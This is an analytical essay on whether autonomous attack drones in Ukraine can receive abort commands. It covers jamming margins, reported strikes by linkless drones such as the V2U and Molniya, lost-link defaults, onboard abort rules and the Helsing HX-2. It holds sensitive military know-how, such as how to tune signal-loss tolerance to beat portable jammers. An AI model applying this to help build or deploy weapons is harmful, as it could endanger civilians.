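Suppose an abort channel and a steering channel each use a bandwidth of 10 megahertz, or 10 million cycles a second. Each needs a margin of 10 decibels, which means the signal has to end up ten times stronger than the remaining interference. The abort channel carries 100 bits a second and the steering channel carries 50,000. The abort channel then works against a jammer up to 10,000 times stronger than its signal, while the steering channel works only if the jammer is no more than 20 times stronger.

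The square law gives the distance at which each channel fails. If the operator and the jammer transmit with the same power, the steering channel fails when the operator is √20, or about 4.5, times as far from the drone as the jammer is. The abort channel lasts until the operator is 100 times as far. For an operator 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer would have to be within about 2.2 kilometres of the drone to block steering and within 100 metres to block an abort command.

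| Channel | Tolerable jamming | Distance from jammer at failure, equal power | Distance at failure, jammer 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, 50,000 bits a second | 13 dB | 2.2 km | 22 km |
| Abort, 100 bits a second | 40 dB | 100 m | 1 km |

When a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a jammer at the target, and the jammer is as powerful as the operator's transmitter, the operator loses steering control about 80 seconds before impact. Software would have to fly the drone from then on, but the operator could still send an abort until 3.6 seconds before impact.

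Against the stronger jammer, the abort channel fails 36 seconds before impact. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometre, the average in the CSIS study, could not be recalled after lock-on. If it locked on at 2 kilometres, it could still receive an abort command for another 36 seconds. Because the abort channel needs little capacity, designers could also combine it with a relay or a directional antenna. Either could offset the jammer's hundredfold advantage, so that the channel would again fail only at 100 metres.

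These distances assume that both signals travel through open space and that the drone's antenna receives them equally well. Near the ground, hills and trees may weaken the operator's signal far more than the signal from a jammer beside the target. Weakening the operator's signal a hundredfold has the same effect as making the jammer 100 times stronger, and the abort channel then fails at 1 kilometre. The calculation also assumes that the jammer spreads its power evenly over the band and cannot copy the secret pattern. A very strong signal may overload a cheap receiver before the receiver can separate the abort command from the interference.

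The low data rate also delays the abort. An abort command has to identify the drone and include a secret code, or the enemy could forge it, as the Allies forged commands to German bombs. If that takes 100 bits, the message takes one second to send, during which the drone flies 28 metres. The designer can make the channel harder to jam by lowering the data rate further, but then each abort takes longer to arrive.

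### An abort channel with no picture

An abort channel that carries 100 bits a second cannot show the operator anything useful. A small still picture of 10 kilobytes would take more than 13 minutes to send. The operator would therefore use the channel mainly to abort a strike in response to news from elsewhere, such as word of a ceasefire or a warning from the pilot of a second drone overhead.

News of a ceasefire usually arrives minutes or hours before it is needed to stop a strike, so even a slow channel could save lives. Aborting is harder when a child runs into the road ten seconds before impact, because somebody has to be watching.

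The thin link Scharre argues for would partly solve this, because the drone could send still pictures instead of video. At 50,000 bits a second, the same picture takes 1.6 seconds to send. The operator's station receives the pictures, as it does the video, so a jammer near the target has no distance advantage. The pictures can get through even if the jammer is up to 20 times more powerful than the drone's transmitter.

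But a small drone's transmitter is usually much weaker than a jammer on a vehicle. If the jammer is 100 times stronger, the drone could still get through by slowing to 5,000 bits a second, but each picture would take 16 seconds to send. The operator would see two pictures in the last kilometre. They might be enough to recognise a bus or an ambulance, but they probably wouldn't show the child.

### Why drones may lack an abort channel

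It is unclear whether any fielded weapon has a separate channel for aborts. Weapons known for late aborts, such as Delilah and Switchblade, appear to receive the abort order over the same link as their other commands. US missiles on test flights, however, normally carry a separate receiver for a destruct command, so that a safety officer can blow them up if they stray. The United States does not put these receivers on its operational nuclear missiles. A common objection to doing so is that an enemy might learn to send the command.

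The same worry applies to drones, although a secret code makes forgery very unlikely. If each drone has its own code, capturing one does not endanger the rest. But somebody then has to issue the codes and make sure each drone's operator has the right one, which is a burden for units that use up several drones a day.

Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving out an abort receiver. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026. If we assume an extra receiver costs $20, putting one on every drone would cost $180 million, well under 1 percent of that budget. On some drones, software might be able to add a slow abort mode to the existing command radio for less.

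A more likely reason is that few buyers ask for an abort channel. It does not help a drone hit its target, which was all that Brave1's trial measured. The extra receiver also adds weight and another part that can fail. A commander who expects to cancel one strike in a hundred may prefer to spend the money on more drones.

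## 2024 to 2026: drones sent with no link at all

Some drones in Ukraine have flown with no receiver of any kind, so nobody could abort their attacks after launch. If jamming cuts a drone's link 400 metres from the target, its operator cannot abort the attack in about the last 14 seconds of flight. If a drone with no link flies 40 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, nobody can call it off for 40 minutes, long enough for a bus to stop beside the target or for a ceasefire to begin.

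Almost everything known about these drones comes from people who supplied them or from the side they attacked.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that drones with no operator had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes to an area people had chosen near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets, selected them and attacked. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, adding that the drones would kill everything they saw.

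Kokhanovskyy said that a Ukrainian military unit had run the test and that he was not there, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. No footage shows the strikes. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and investigators concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit them. But artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers and wrecking trucks on that front, so the later search is weak evidence that the quadcopters were responsible.

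The date is uncertain too. Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar.

Accounts also differ about the link. Kokhanovskyy's words suggest that the drones never had one. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that they cut their link and then searched for targets. In that case, an operator might have been able to recall them on the way. Roman Svitan, a flight instructor, gave a third version in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, saying that "Terminator" is software that starts working when a drone loses contact with its operator. If so, Russian jamming could have set off the search for targets. Kokhanovskyy's version is probably the most reliable because he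 was closest to the project, although he too was repeating what others had told him.

He also has a commercial interest in the story. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Still, a supplier who wanted to advertise would probably have claimed more than about three hits from ten drones.

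Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions have held the project back since the test, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026). An academic quoted by *New Scientist* inferred instead that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts. The success rates give this inference some support. If each target took one drone, about 30 percent of the drones succeeded. That is better than the 10–20 percent CSIS reported for drones flown by hand, but far below the 70–80 percent it reported for drones with autonomous guidance, for which a person usually still chose the target. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies struggled with AI drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic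 drones instead. Ukraine therefore had military as well as legal reasons not to continue the experiment.

An operator with a video link could have seen a soldier surrendering or lying wounded and turned the drone away. Even without video, an operator with a command link would have had ten minutes to call off the attack before the search began.

### The V2U loses its modem and gets another

Russia's V2U is a small winged drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. It entered combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence believes it navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, and says it can search for and select targets by itself.

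The early V2U nevertheless had a link. It carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a Russian operator could fly it by video over Ukraine's mobile network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Where the network had coverage, an operator could probably have aborted an attack even if the drone had picked the target.

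On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov reported the best-known V2U attack. He said seven of the drones had formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and dived at cars and people in the marketplace. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls this an attempted strike and gives no casualty figures. CSIS later wrote that the group had left its planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, and took this as a sign that the drones had chosen their targets and made a decision as a group.

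The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Beskrestnov was interpreting the drones' behaviour, and it is unclear how anyone outside the Russian unit knew the original mission. An operator could have redirected the drones to the market, or watched them choose it and let them continue. Long War Journal adds that Russia might have programmed the V2U to treat civilian vehicles as targets, because soldiers on both sides use them.

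If operators did have a working link that day, they could have looked at the market and called off the attack while the drones circled. The attack is therefore poor evidence that the lack of a link endangers civilians.

CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those intercepted in October and November did not. The change probably began slightly before October. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* says that Beskrestnov had reported at least three V2Us without a modem by late September.

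CSIS calls this "a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation". But by early March 2026, Beskrestnov had reported a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Such a modem would have let an operator control the drone again.

| Date | The V2U's link |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seven drones reported over Velykyi Burluk, when V2Us still carried modems |
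| June–July 2025 | Intercepted drones carry mobile-network modems |
| Late September 2025 | At least three drones found without a modem |
| October–November 2025 | Intercepted drones carry no modem or other external link |
| Early March 2026 | A drone found with a mesh modem |

These finds are a small sample, and Russia may have flown V2Us with and without modems at the same time. But they show that a military can remove the ability to abort a strike and restore it within about half a year.

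The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a drone without communication channels that has attacked crowds at a market. If this refers to the attack in Velykyi Burluk, the entry combines an attack in May with a lack of communication channels that was first reported in September.

### The Molniya without an antenna

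In 2026 Russia also removed the link from some of its Molniyas, which earlier had at most lock-on guidance. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous AI drones in the city of Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov said the new Molniyas have no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation. They follow a route by comparing camera images with stored ones, then look for a target at the end.

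The Molniya matters more than the V2U because it is so cheap, with an initial price of about $300 according to CSIS. There appears to be no public count of how many fly without an antenna. Beskrestnov said that Russia was using AI on Molniyas on all fronts and that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month. That figure seems far too high, since CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the main model in September 2025, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* reports up to ten launches a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, or at most about 300 a month.

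### Three deaths at a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe that people programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station and that software then picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

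The software therefore selected from a narrow range of options. Someone on the Russian side had already decided to send an explosive drone to a civilian petrol station in a city, and that decision created most of the danger.

The evidence that nobody could have called the drone off is fairly strong. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, and a drone needs an antenna to receive radio commands. According to Meduza, this one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, though that alone would not prove they had no command link, because a drone can receive without transmitting. Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before the attack, with a camera and a computer but no antenna.

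The evidence that software chose the target is more complicated. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones, but these prove little by themselves, since The Insider reports that Ukraine found the same kind in a Russian cruise missile, and Skydio's drones use similar ones. The stored data is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said it was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain, along with code showing which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

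The published evidence has gaps, however. The officials showed reporters two other drones, which had not exploded, and the *New York Times* article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but that doesn't establish what the software did. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, places the computer in the wreckage from this strike, whereas The Insider describes computers in the wreckage of other drones. The published accounts don't include the code, so outside experts can't check how the officials read it.

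Even the code did not fully show what happened. The drone hit the wall before reaching a propane tank, so it is unclear whether it had already selected one or was still following its route. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been the drone's failure to fly round a building, not a failure to tell a civilian from a soldier.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That is probably right if it refers only to the drone's equipment. It is less certain that the software had chosen anything by the time the three people died.

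### What an operator might have done

An operator with a video link could have seen the building in the drone's way and perhaps people near the petrol station. If the drone flew 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour (assumed figures), the operator would have had about 18 minutes to turn it back.

Aborting in the last few seconds would have been harder. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya drones add machine vision tracking*, Beskrestnov said that Russia added lock-on guidance to the Molniya mainly for when it loses radio contact near the ground. In a city, buildings could have blocked the signal just as the wall came into view, so the operator might have had to abort earlier, without knowing that the drone would hit a building.

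The operator might also not have wanted to abort. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A pilot on the same mission could have steered round the building and hit the tanks, possibly killing more people. A link would have helped only if a commander or pilot had wanted to stop the attack.

A shell fired from 20 kilometres away lands within a minute or two, but a drone with no link can arrive much later, when different people may be at the target. Kramer mentions experts who argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can check its target before striking may be safer than a shell, which cannot. To offset the risk of arriving later, the drone would have to recognise reasons to abort the strike, and there is no public evidence that Russia programmed this Molniya to avoid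 people.

### Reasons to leave out the receiver

Jamming is a good reason to build a drone that can finish its attack alone, but not to remove its receiver. A drone that can find its way and its target by itself can still attack when its command link is jammed. If it kept its receiver on, it could also obey any abort order that got through.

The wish to avoid detection explains more of the decision to remove the link. Ukrainian troops use detectors to pick up the video signals that drones send. Euromaidan Press reports that the Molniya, which has no antenna, emits no signal, so it may go undetected until it has almost reached its target. But a drone needs only a receiver, not a transmitter, to accept an abort command, and a simple receiver emits almost no signal. Russia could therefore have kept a way to recall the Molniya without making it much easier to detect.

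The V2U's mobile-network modem had to transmit to stay connected, so Russia had to switch the modem off or remove it to make the drone silent.

Protecting operators is another strong motive. Kramer writes that drone pilots have become prime targets, and a pilot who transmits throughout a flight gives the enemy time to find the antenna. A crew that launches a linkless drone can leave at once, as the crews of the Bat glide bomb could in 1945. Calibre Defence adds that drones that can work as a group could save manpower, since each fibre-optic drone needs its own operator. But an operator who transmits only to abort would usually send nothing, and one person could watch for reasons to abort the strikes of several drones. Both motives justify giving up continuous steering but don't require giving up the abort command.

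Losing access to a network is a better explanation for the V2U's missing modems. Its link depended on Ukrainian phone companies, which could block a SIM card once Ukraine had identified it. In June 2025 Ukraine was considering a law that would require all mobile users to be identified, according to dev.ua (2025). The first reports of V2Us without modems came about three months later. No one has shown that Russia removed the modems for this reason, but the link that returned in 2026 did not depend on Ukraine's phone companies, which fits the explanation well.

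That explanation is weaker for the Molniya, because Russia could probably have given the new ones a link other than Starlink. Some Molniyas had reportedly used Starlink, and SpaceX cut off Russia's terminals in February 2026, three months before the tests in Zaporizhzhia began. But Russia already had mesh modems by then, and an updated Molniya carried one similar to the V2U's, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia integrates Chinese mesh modems into V2U strike drones*.

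Russia may also have left out the link as an experiment. Euromaidan Press reports that, according to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, two formations are the main users of the antenna-less Molniya. Russia uses both to try out new drone technology in the Zaporizhzhia area. But a drone with no link sends nothing back, which makes the results of an experiment hard to learn. In the 2024 test, Ukraine had to send other drones to look for the results. If Russia had the same problem, it may have chosen petrol stations partly because local news would quickly report an explosion at one. Kramer writes that the reason for choosing these targets is unclear.

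The simplest explanation for the missing receiver may be that nobody asked for one, as with separate abort channels. A receiver mainly lets someone change their mind after launch, which may have mattered little to a unit aiming at petrol stations.

Jamming is still part of the explanation because it made self-guidance more valuable. So did the loss of radio contact near the ground, and Svitan cites both as reasons for autonomy. But Russia also flies Molniyas on fibre-optic cable. These drones emit no radio signal either, and an operator stays in control, so jamming did not force Russia to give up the power to abort.

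### Ukraine's tests in Crimea and the attack on Kyiv

Ukraine has returned to onboard target selection since the test near Bakhmut, although its rules still require a person to approve the final stage of an attack. Fedorov, who lost his post as defence minister in the summer of 2026, told the *New York Times* in late July that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza adds that the tests are taking place in Russian-occupied Crimea and that nobody has reported any deaths from them. The lack of reports is limited reassurance, because Russia controls the area and a drone without a link could not send back a record of whom it had hit.

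It is unclear whether Ukraine's test drones can receive an abort command. Most of Crimea is too far from Ukrainian-held territory for a direct radio link to a low-flying drone, but a satellite link or a relay could reach one there.

In July Beskrestnov predicted that Russia would add the same kind of AI to its much larger Shaheds. He said that jammed Shaheds used their own target acquisition in the attack on Kyiv on 2 December, which fits that prediction. But operators had been directly controlling at least some of those drones until jamming cut the radio link. They could have recalled the drones before they reached the jammed area, and might have regained control if the drones had left it. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could not have been recalled at any point in its flight.

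## From 2024: what a weapon does when its link is lost

Unlike the Molniya that struck in Zaporizhzhia, most drones with a radio link take off under someone's control and may lose that control in flight. Designers or crews choose before launch what the drone will do if this happens, a setting called the lost-link default.

A consumer camera drone that loses its signal usually flies back to where it took off. This is a poor default for a weapon because it brings a live charge back to the crew and may show the enemy where they are. Many one-way drones also lack the battery for the trip. Waiting for the link to return suits a winged drone better than an FPV. A winged drone could turn back out of the jammed area and circle, but circling drains the battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot it down.

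An armed drone that aborts a strike by stopping its motors over a town may still kill someone. To abort safely, it needs an empty place to crash or a way to disarm its charge first.

The remaining option is to continue. If a person has already marked the target, continuing carries out that person's decision, and the Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications allowed it for that reason. If the link fails before anyone has marked a target, a drone with only lock-on guidance has nothing to attack, but one with onboard target selection can still attack something no person has looked at.

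### Rules that end an attack without an order

Onboard abort logic makes the default conditional, so that the weapon continues unless something specified in advance goes wrong.

The simplest condition is a time limit, which ends the attack when a set period has passed since launch or since the weapon's last contact with the operator. The idea is older than guided weapons. A 1907 Hague convention required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A time limit makes little difference to a drone that hits half a minute after locking on, but it matters for one that circles, waits beside a road or flies 40 kilometres.

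A second kind of rule confines the weapon to a permitted area. The weapon then has to calculate its position, and an enemy can cause errors by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation. Such errors can end a proper attack or let the weapon strike outside its area. Comparing the ground below with stored pictures doesn't rely on satellite signals, but it works less well over snow or at night.

The weapon can also break off its attack when its camera loses the target. The designer has to decide how long it should continue with poor images before doing so. If the limit is a few frames, the weapon will abandon real tanks whenever dust blows past, but if it is several seconds, the weapon may follow the wrong vehicle out of the dust.

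Under the strictest rule, the operator's station sends a short coded "continue" message every second or so, and the weapon aborts if the messages stop. Jamming therefore ends the strike, but if the weapon aborted only on command, jamming that command would let the strike go ahead.

Whether a weapon aborts when its link is lost largely depends on how long it tolerates having no signal. If a jammer cuts the link 400 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour spends its last 14.4 seconds without a signal. It aborts if its tolerance is two seconds and hits if its tolerance is 15 seconds. A tolerance of 11 seconds would be enough to get past the portable jammers that CSIS described, which reach 200 to 300 metres. A manufacturer could therefore advertise that its drone requires a "continue" signal, but set the tolerance so high that losing the signal near the target never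 stopped the drone.

### What the rules cannot detect

All of these rules depend on the weapon's clock, position estimate, receiver and camera. They can stop an attack if the truck has driven away or the drone has drifted over the wrong village, but they can't respond to anything that doesn't affect the weapon's measurements.

Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, similarly says in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that without a link, a decision to strike would be based only on data already on the drone, and that battlefield conditions change fast.

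Two well-known mistaken strikes with earlier weapons would have passed a check on the target's location. In February 1991 American aircraft bombed a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, which US planners took for a military command centre, and killed more than 400 civilians. The building was in the right place and looked as expected, so no check on position or appearance would have stopped the attack. In May 1999 satellite-guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. By the US account, planners had given the bombs the location of the wrong building. A permitted area drawn around those coordinates would have included the embassy, so the check would have allowed the strike.

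A school is a similar case, since from above it can look much like an office. Planners can load the positions of known schools before launch so that the weapon does not strike them, but this does not protect a school that moved into an empty warehouse last week. Someone could telephone an operator with news of the move, and the operator could abort the strike if the link still worked.

A weapon without a link cannot receive notice of a ceasefire either, but a time limit can reduce the danger. If every drone expires 45 minutes after launch, an hour's notice ensures that drones already in the air expire before the ceasefire begins, but they could still strike after a ceasefire that takes effect immediately.

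### If silence means abort

Aborting whenever the link fails is the safest default for bystanders, but it is also the default commanders have most reason to reject. An enemy who knows about the setting can protect anything valuable just by keeping a jammer running beside it.

Armies bought lock-on guidance partly to stop jammers from protecting targets. A unit that bought a tracking module for this reason would gain almost nothing from it if the drone aborted when jammed. A jammer could in principle protect a hospital or power station too, but armies are more likely to use their jammers to protect rocket launchers.

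An enemy can exploit onboard rules in the same way, but with less effect. Smoke may trigger a rule for when a drone loses its target, and if drones are programmed not to attack minivans, soldiers will ride in minivans. These tricks mostly have to fool one drone at a time, while a jammer can stop every drone of a certain type at once.

### The choice in numbers

An invented example shows the drawbacks of each default. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones. Of these strikes, 950 are proper, and someone with full information would cancel the other 50. Jamming breaks the link on 600 flights, and is equally likely to do so whether or not the strike is proper. An operator who still has a link stops half of the strikes that should not happen. If nothing stops a drone, it hits 70 percent of the time.

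If drones continue after losing the link, 70 percent of the 950 proper strikes succeed, for 665 proper hits. Of the 50 bad strikes, 20 have a working link, and operators stop 10 of those. The other 10 go ahead, as do the 30 that lose the link. Seventy percent of these 40 succeed, for 28 wrongful hits.

If drones abort when they lose the link, only the 400 connected flights can end in a hit. Those flights produce 266 proper hits and 7 wrongful ones.

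If onboard rules take over only after the link fails, and they stop 40 percent of the bad strikes and mistakenly stop 10 percent of the proper ones, the disconnected flights produce 359 proper hits and about 13 wrongful ones. Adding the connected flights brings the totals to about 625 proper hits and 20 wrongful ones.

Aborting looks far safer only if the commander doesn't launch more drones to make up for the missing hits. Reaching 665 proper hits would take 2.5 times as many launches and raise the number of wrongful hits to 17.5.

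| After losing the link, the drone | Proper hits per 1,000 launches | Wrongful hits per 1,000 launches | Launches needed for 665 proper hits | Wrongful hits with that many launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 665 | 28 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Follows onboard rules | 625 | 20 | 1,064 | 21 |
| Aborts | 266 | 7 | 2,500 | 17.5 |

For the same military result, aborting when the link is lost avoids about ten of the 28 wrongful hits, and onboard rules avoid about seven. But aborting is far more expensive. It needs 1,500 extra drones, which at $500 each comes to about $71,000 per wrongful hit avoided. Onboard rules need 64 extra drones, or about $4,500 per wrongful hit avoided. With a $1 million missile, aborting would cost over $140 million per wrongful hit avoided, which no defence ministry is likely to pay.

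An army with only 1,000 drones that adopts onboard rules gives up about five proper hits for every wrongful one it avoids. If it goes further and aborts strikes when the link is lost, it gives up about 28 proper hits for each additional wrongful one it avoids. A commander could reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second, especially if each proper hit protects soldiers.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

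The hit rate doesn't affect the ranking, because it raises or lowers every number in proportion. The share of strikes that should be cancelled doesn't affect it either, provided it is the same in jammed and unjammed flights. The rate of link loss mostly changes how many launches the army needs if its weapons abort when they lose the link. To reach 665 proper hits, it would need 1,250 launches if jamming broke 20 percent of links and 10,000 if jamming broke 90 percent.

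The operator's judgement matters more, because aborting when the link is lost reduces wrongful hits only by leaving every completed strike to a connected person who might stop it. If operators never stopped a bad strike, 2,500 launches that abort on loss would produce 35 wrongful hits, as many as 1,000 launches that continue after it. For the same 665 proper hits, onboard rules produce fewer wrongful hits than aborting if operators stop less than a third of bad strikes or if the rules stop more than 55 percent of them. Tired operators with poor video quite possibly stop less than a third, but no public figure exists for Ukraine.

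The ranking also depends on where the jammers are. The example assumed that jamming is unrelated to whether a strike is proper, but an army presumably places most of its jammers near real military equipment. Suppose that only 12 of the 50 bad strikes are among the 600 jammed flights, and 38 are among the other 400. To get 665 proper hits, the attacking army would then cause about 22 wrongful hits if its drones continue after losing the link, about 20 if they follow onboard rules, and about 35 if they abort. Aborting becomes the most dangerous default because the army keeps launching drones until it has enough hits, and all of those hits land where nobody is jamming and a larger share of strikes are mistakes. The opposite holds if the enemy jams mainly over cities, where mistakes are more likely.

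The extra launches may also miss the targets the commander wanted to hit. A rocket launcher with a working jammer beside it would survive even if all 2,500 drones were sent at it, because they abort when they lose their link. The 665 hits would fall on less well-protected targets, which are probably less valuable too.

The example also assumes that no one supervised the flight before the link broke. If the link fails only near the target, an operator may already have stopped some bad strikes. If operators had stopped a third of the bad strikes before the jamming began, continuing would cause 21 wrongful hits instead of 28, and aborting would have a much smaller advantage.

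Under most of these assumptions, onboard rules are clearly better than letting the weapon continue. They do not need to be very good to help. With the original numbers, a rule that wrongly stops 10 percent of proper strikes reduces wrongful hits for the same military result if it stops more than about 8 percent of improper strikes.

### Storm Shadow's crash point

At least one cruise missile has long had a rule of this kind. Britain and France developed Storm Shadow, and Ukraine has fired it since 2023. It can fly at least 250 kilometres to a fixed target such as a bunker or bridge. The original version cannot receive orders after launch, so nobody can redirect it or call it off during a flight of about a quarter of an hour.

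Near the target, the Storm Shadow missile climbs, sheds its nose cover and compares the view from a heat-sensing camera with stored information about the target. If it can't find a match and the risk to civilians is high, it flies to a crash point instead of striking. Planners presumably judge that risk before launch, since the missile can't. There appears to be no public record of how often a Storm Shadow has aborted a strike this way.

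This rule largely avoids the incentive problem because it depends on the missile's view of the target, so an enemy cannot trigger it by jamming the command link. The enemy would have to hide or alter the building, which is possible with smoke or nets but harder than switching on a transmitter. Obeying the rule also sacrifices little when the target is fixed, because the commander can attack a bridge again the next day.

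A small drone used against trucks has no stored picture showing a particular truck where it will be, and the truck will have moved by the next day.

### When an operator can cancel an HX-2

It is often hard to find out what newer drones do by default when they lose their link. The German company Helsing unveiled the HX-2, a drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres, in December 2024. Helsing has described the drone to journalists in some detail but has not told them this default, which matters most for an abort.

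UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes how the drone carries out a strike. The drone receives the coordinates and a description of a target that someone has already identified, such as a stationary battle tank. After the operator orders the launch, the drone flies to the area and finds the target by itself. Once the operator confirms that the target is correct, the drone attacks on its own.

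An operator can therefore stop an HX-2 by not launching it or by refusing to confirm. At its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, the HX-2 would fly 100 kilometres in 27 minutes, leaving plenty of time for a warning to arrive from elsewhere.

It is less clear whether the operator can cancel after confirming. Helsing describes the operator as "on the loop", which usually means someone supervises the machine and can step in. According to Janes, Helsing's ground stations also let a person take control of a drone. These descriptions suggest that an operator with a working link could break off the attack. But Janes was describing the ground stations in general, and neither account mentions cancelling in the terminal phase.

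Even if that is possible, there is little time for it. If the operator confirms a kilometre from the target and the drone flies at top speed, impact follows in about 16 seconds. If the link fails 400 metres from the target, and reaction and transmission take 3 seconds, a reason to cancel would have to appear in about the first 7 seconds.

Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* reports that the HX-2's automatic tracking lets it hit the target even if the link fails after confirmation.

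Accounts conflict about what happens if the link fails before confirmation. Calibre Defence writes that letting the software decide to attack would be technically feasible, but that Helsing leaves the decision to humans for ethical reasons. An HX-2 should therefore not attack without a human order. But Janes interpreted Helsing's claim that the drone is immune to electronic warfare as meaning that it could still search for, identify and engage targets without the link. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) similarly says that the drone can "recognize, re-identify, and engage targets" and keep working without its operator.

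The accounts may be compatible. "Re-identify" could mean finding a target again after a person has approved it. Or the software may be able to attack without approval, but customers keep that ability switched off. Helsing's sales chief, Simon Brünjes, said in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the drone's automatic target recognition, so as to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens, according to Fiorenza in *Ukraine conflict*. If so, a Ukrainian HX-2 that lost its link early would have no approved way to pick a target, though a software setting is easy to change. There appears to be no public statement of whether a drone in that situation circles, returns or crashes.

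Helsing does have plans for what an HX-2 would do if it lost sight of its target. UAS Vision reports that, at present, a drone blinded by a smoke grenade in its final approach would miss a vehicle that moved. Niklas Köhler, Helsing's co-chief executive, said that a future version might wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. The purpose of a second approach is to hit the vehicle, but it would also give the operator another chance to cancel if the link had come back.

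### The HX-2 under jamming

Most reports other than Helsing's own describe the HX-2's first results in Ukraine as poor. An internal German military presentation from November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained, said that some of the drones had failed to take off. Some also lacked the software for navigating, finding targets and steering in the terminal phase, and jamming near the front disrupted the links to operators, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Militarnyi's *WELT* reports that only a quarter of the drones launched in one Ukrainian unit's front-line tests. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult. The German newspaper WELT put the drone's accuracy in Ukraine at 35 percent.

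An HX-2 without terminal guidance software will probably miss if jamming cuts its link, whatever Helsing intended it to do by default.

Helsing rejected the account, saying that it did not know of the presentation and that it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* reports that the company also objected to Bloomberg's reliance on an unverified internal document. Kyiv Post reports that Bloomberg had also spoken to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones had performed. Helsing said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2, and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. That could be true even if the early drones were faulty, since a unit may ask for more once the maker has fixed them.

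A trial in Lithuania in 2026 went much better. According to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*, the HX-2 flew 17 sorties and scored 15 hits and two near misses. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said it could find and track targets with its onboard vision and fly "even under jamming".

Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two results. A drone with a true hit rate of 35 percent would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring 15 or more hits in 17 attempts. Helsing had probably fixed the faults by then, and the trial was probably also easier than combat at the front. It is unclear how many of the 17 sorties faced jamming, how strong it was, or how close to the target it broke the link.

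The trial is good evidence that the HX-2 can hit a target without much help from its operator. It doesn't show whether the operator can abort a strike, because none of the published results describe an attempt to cancel one.

### A Swedish drone chooses its target

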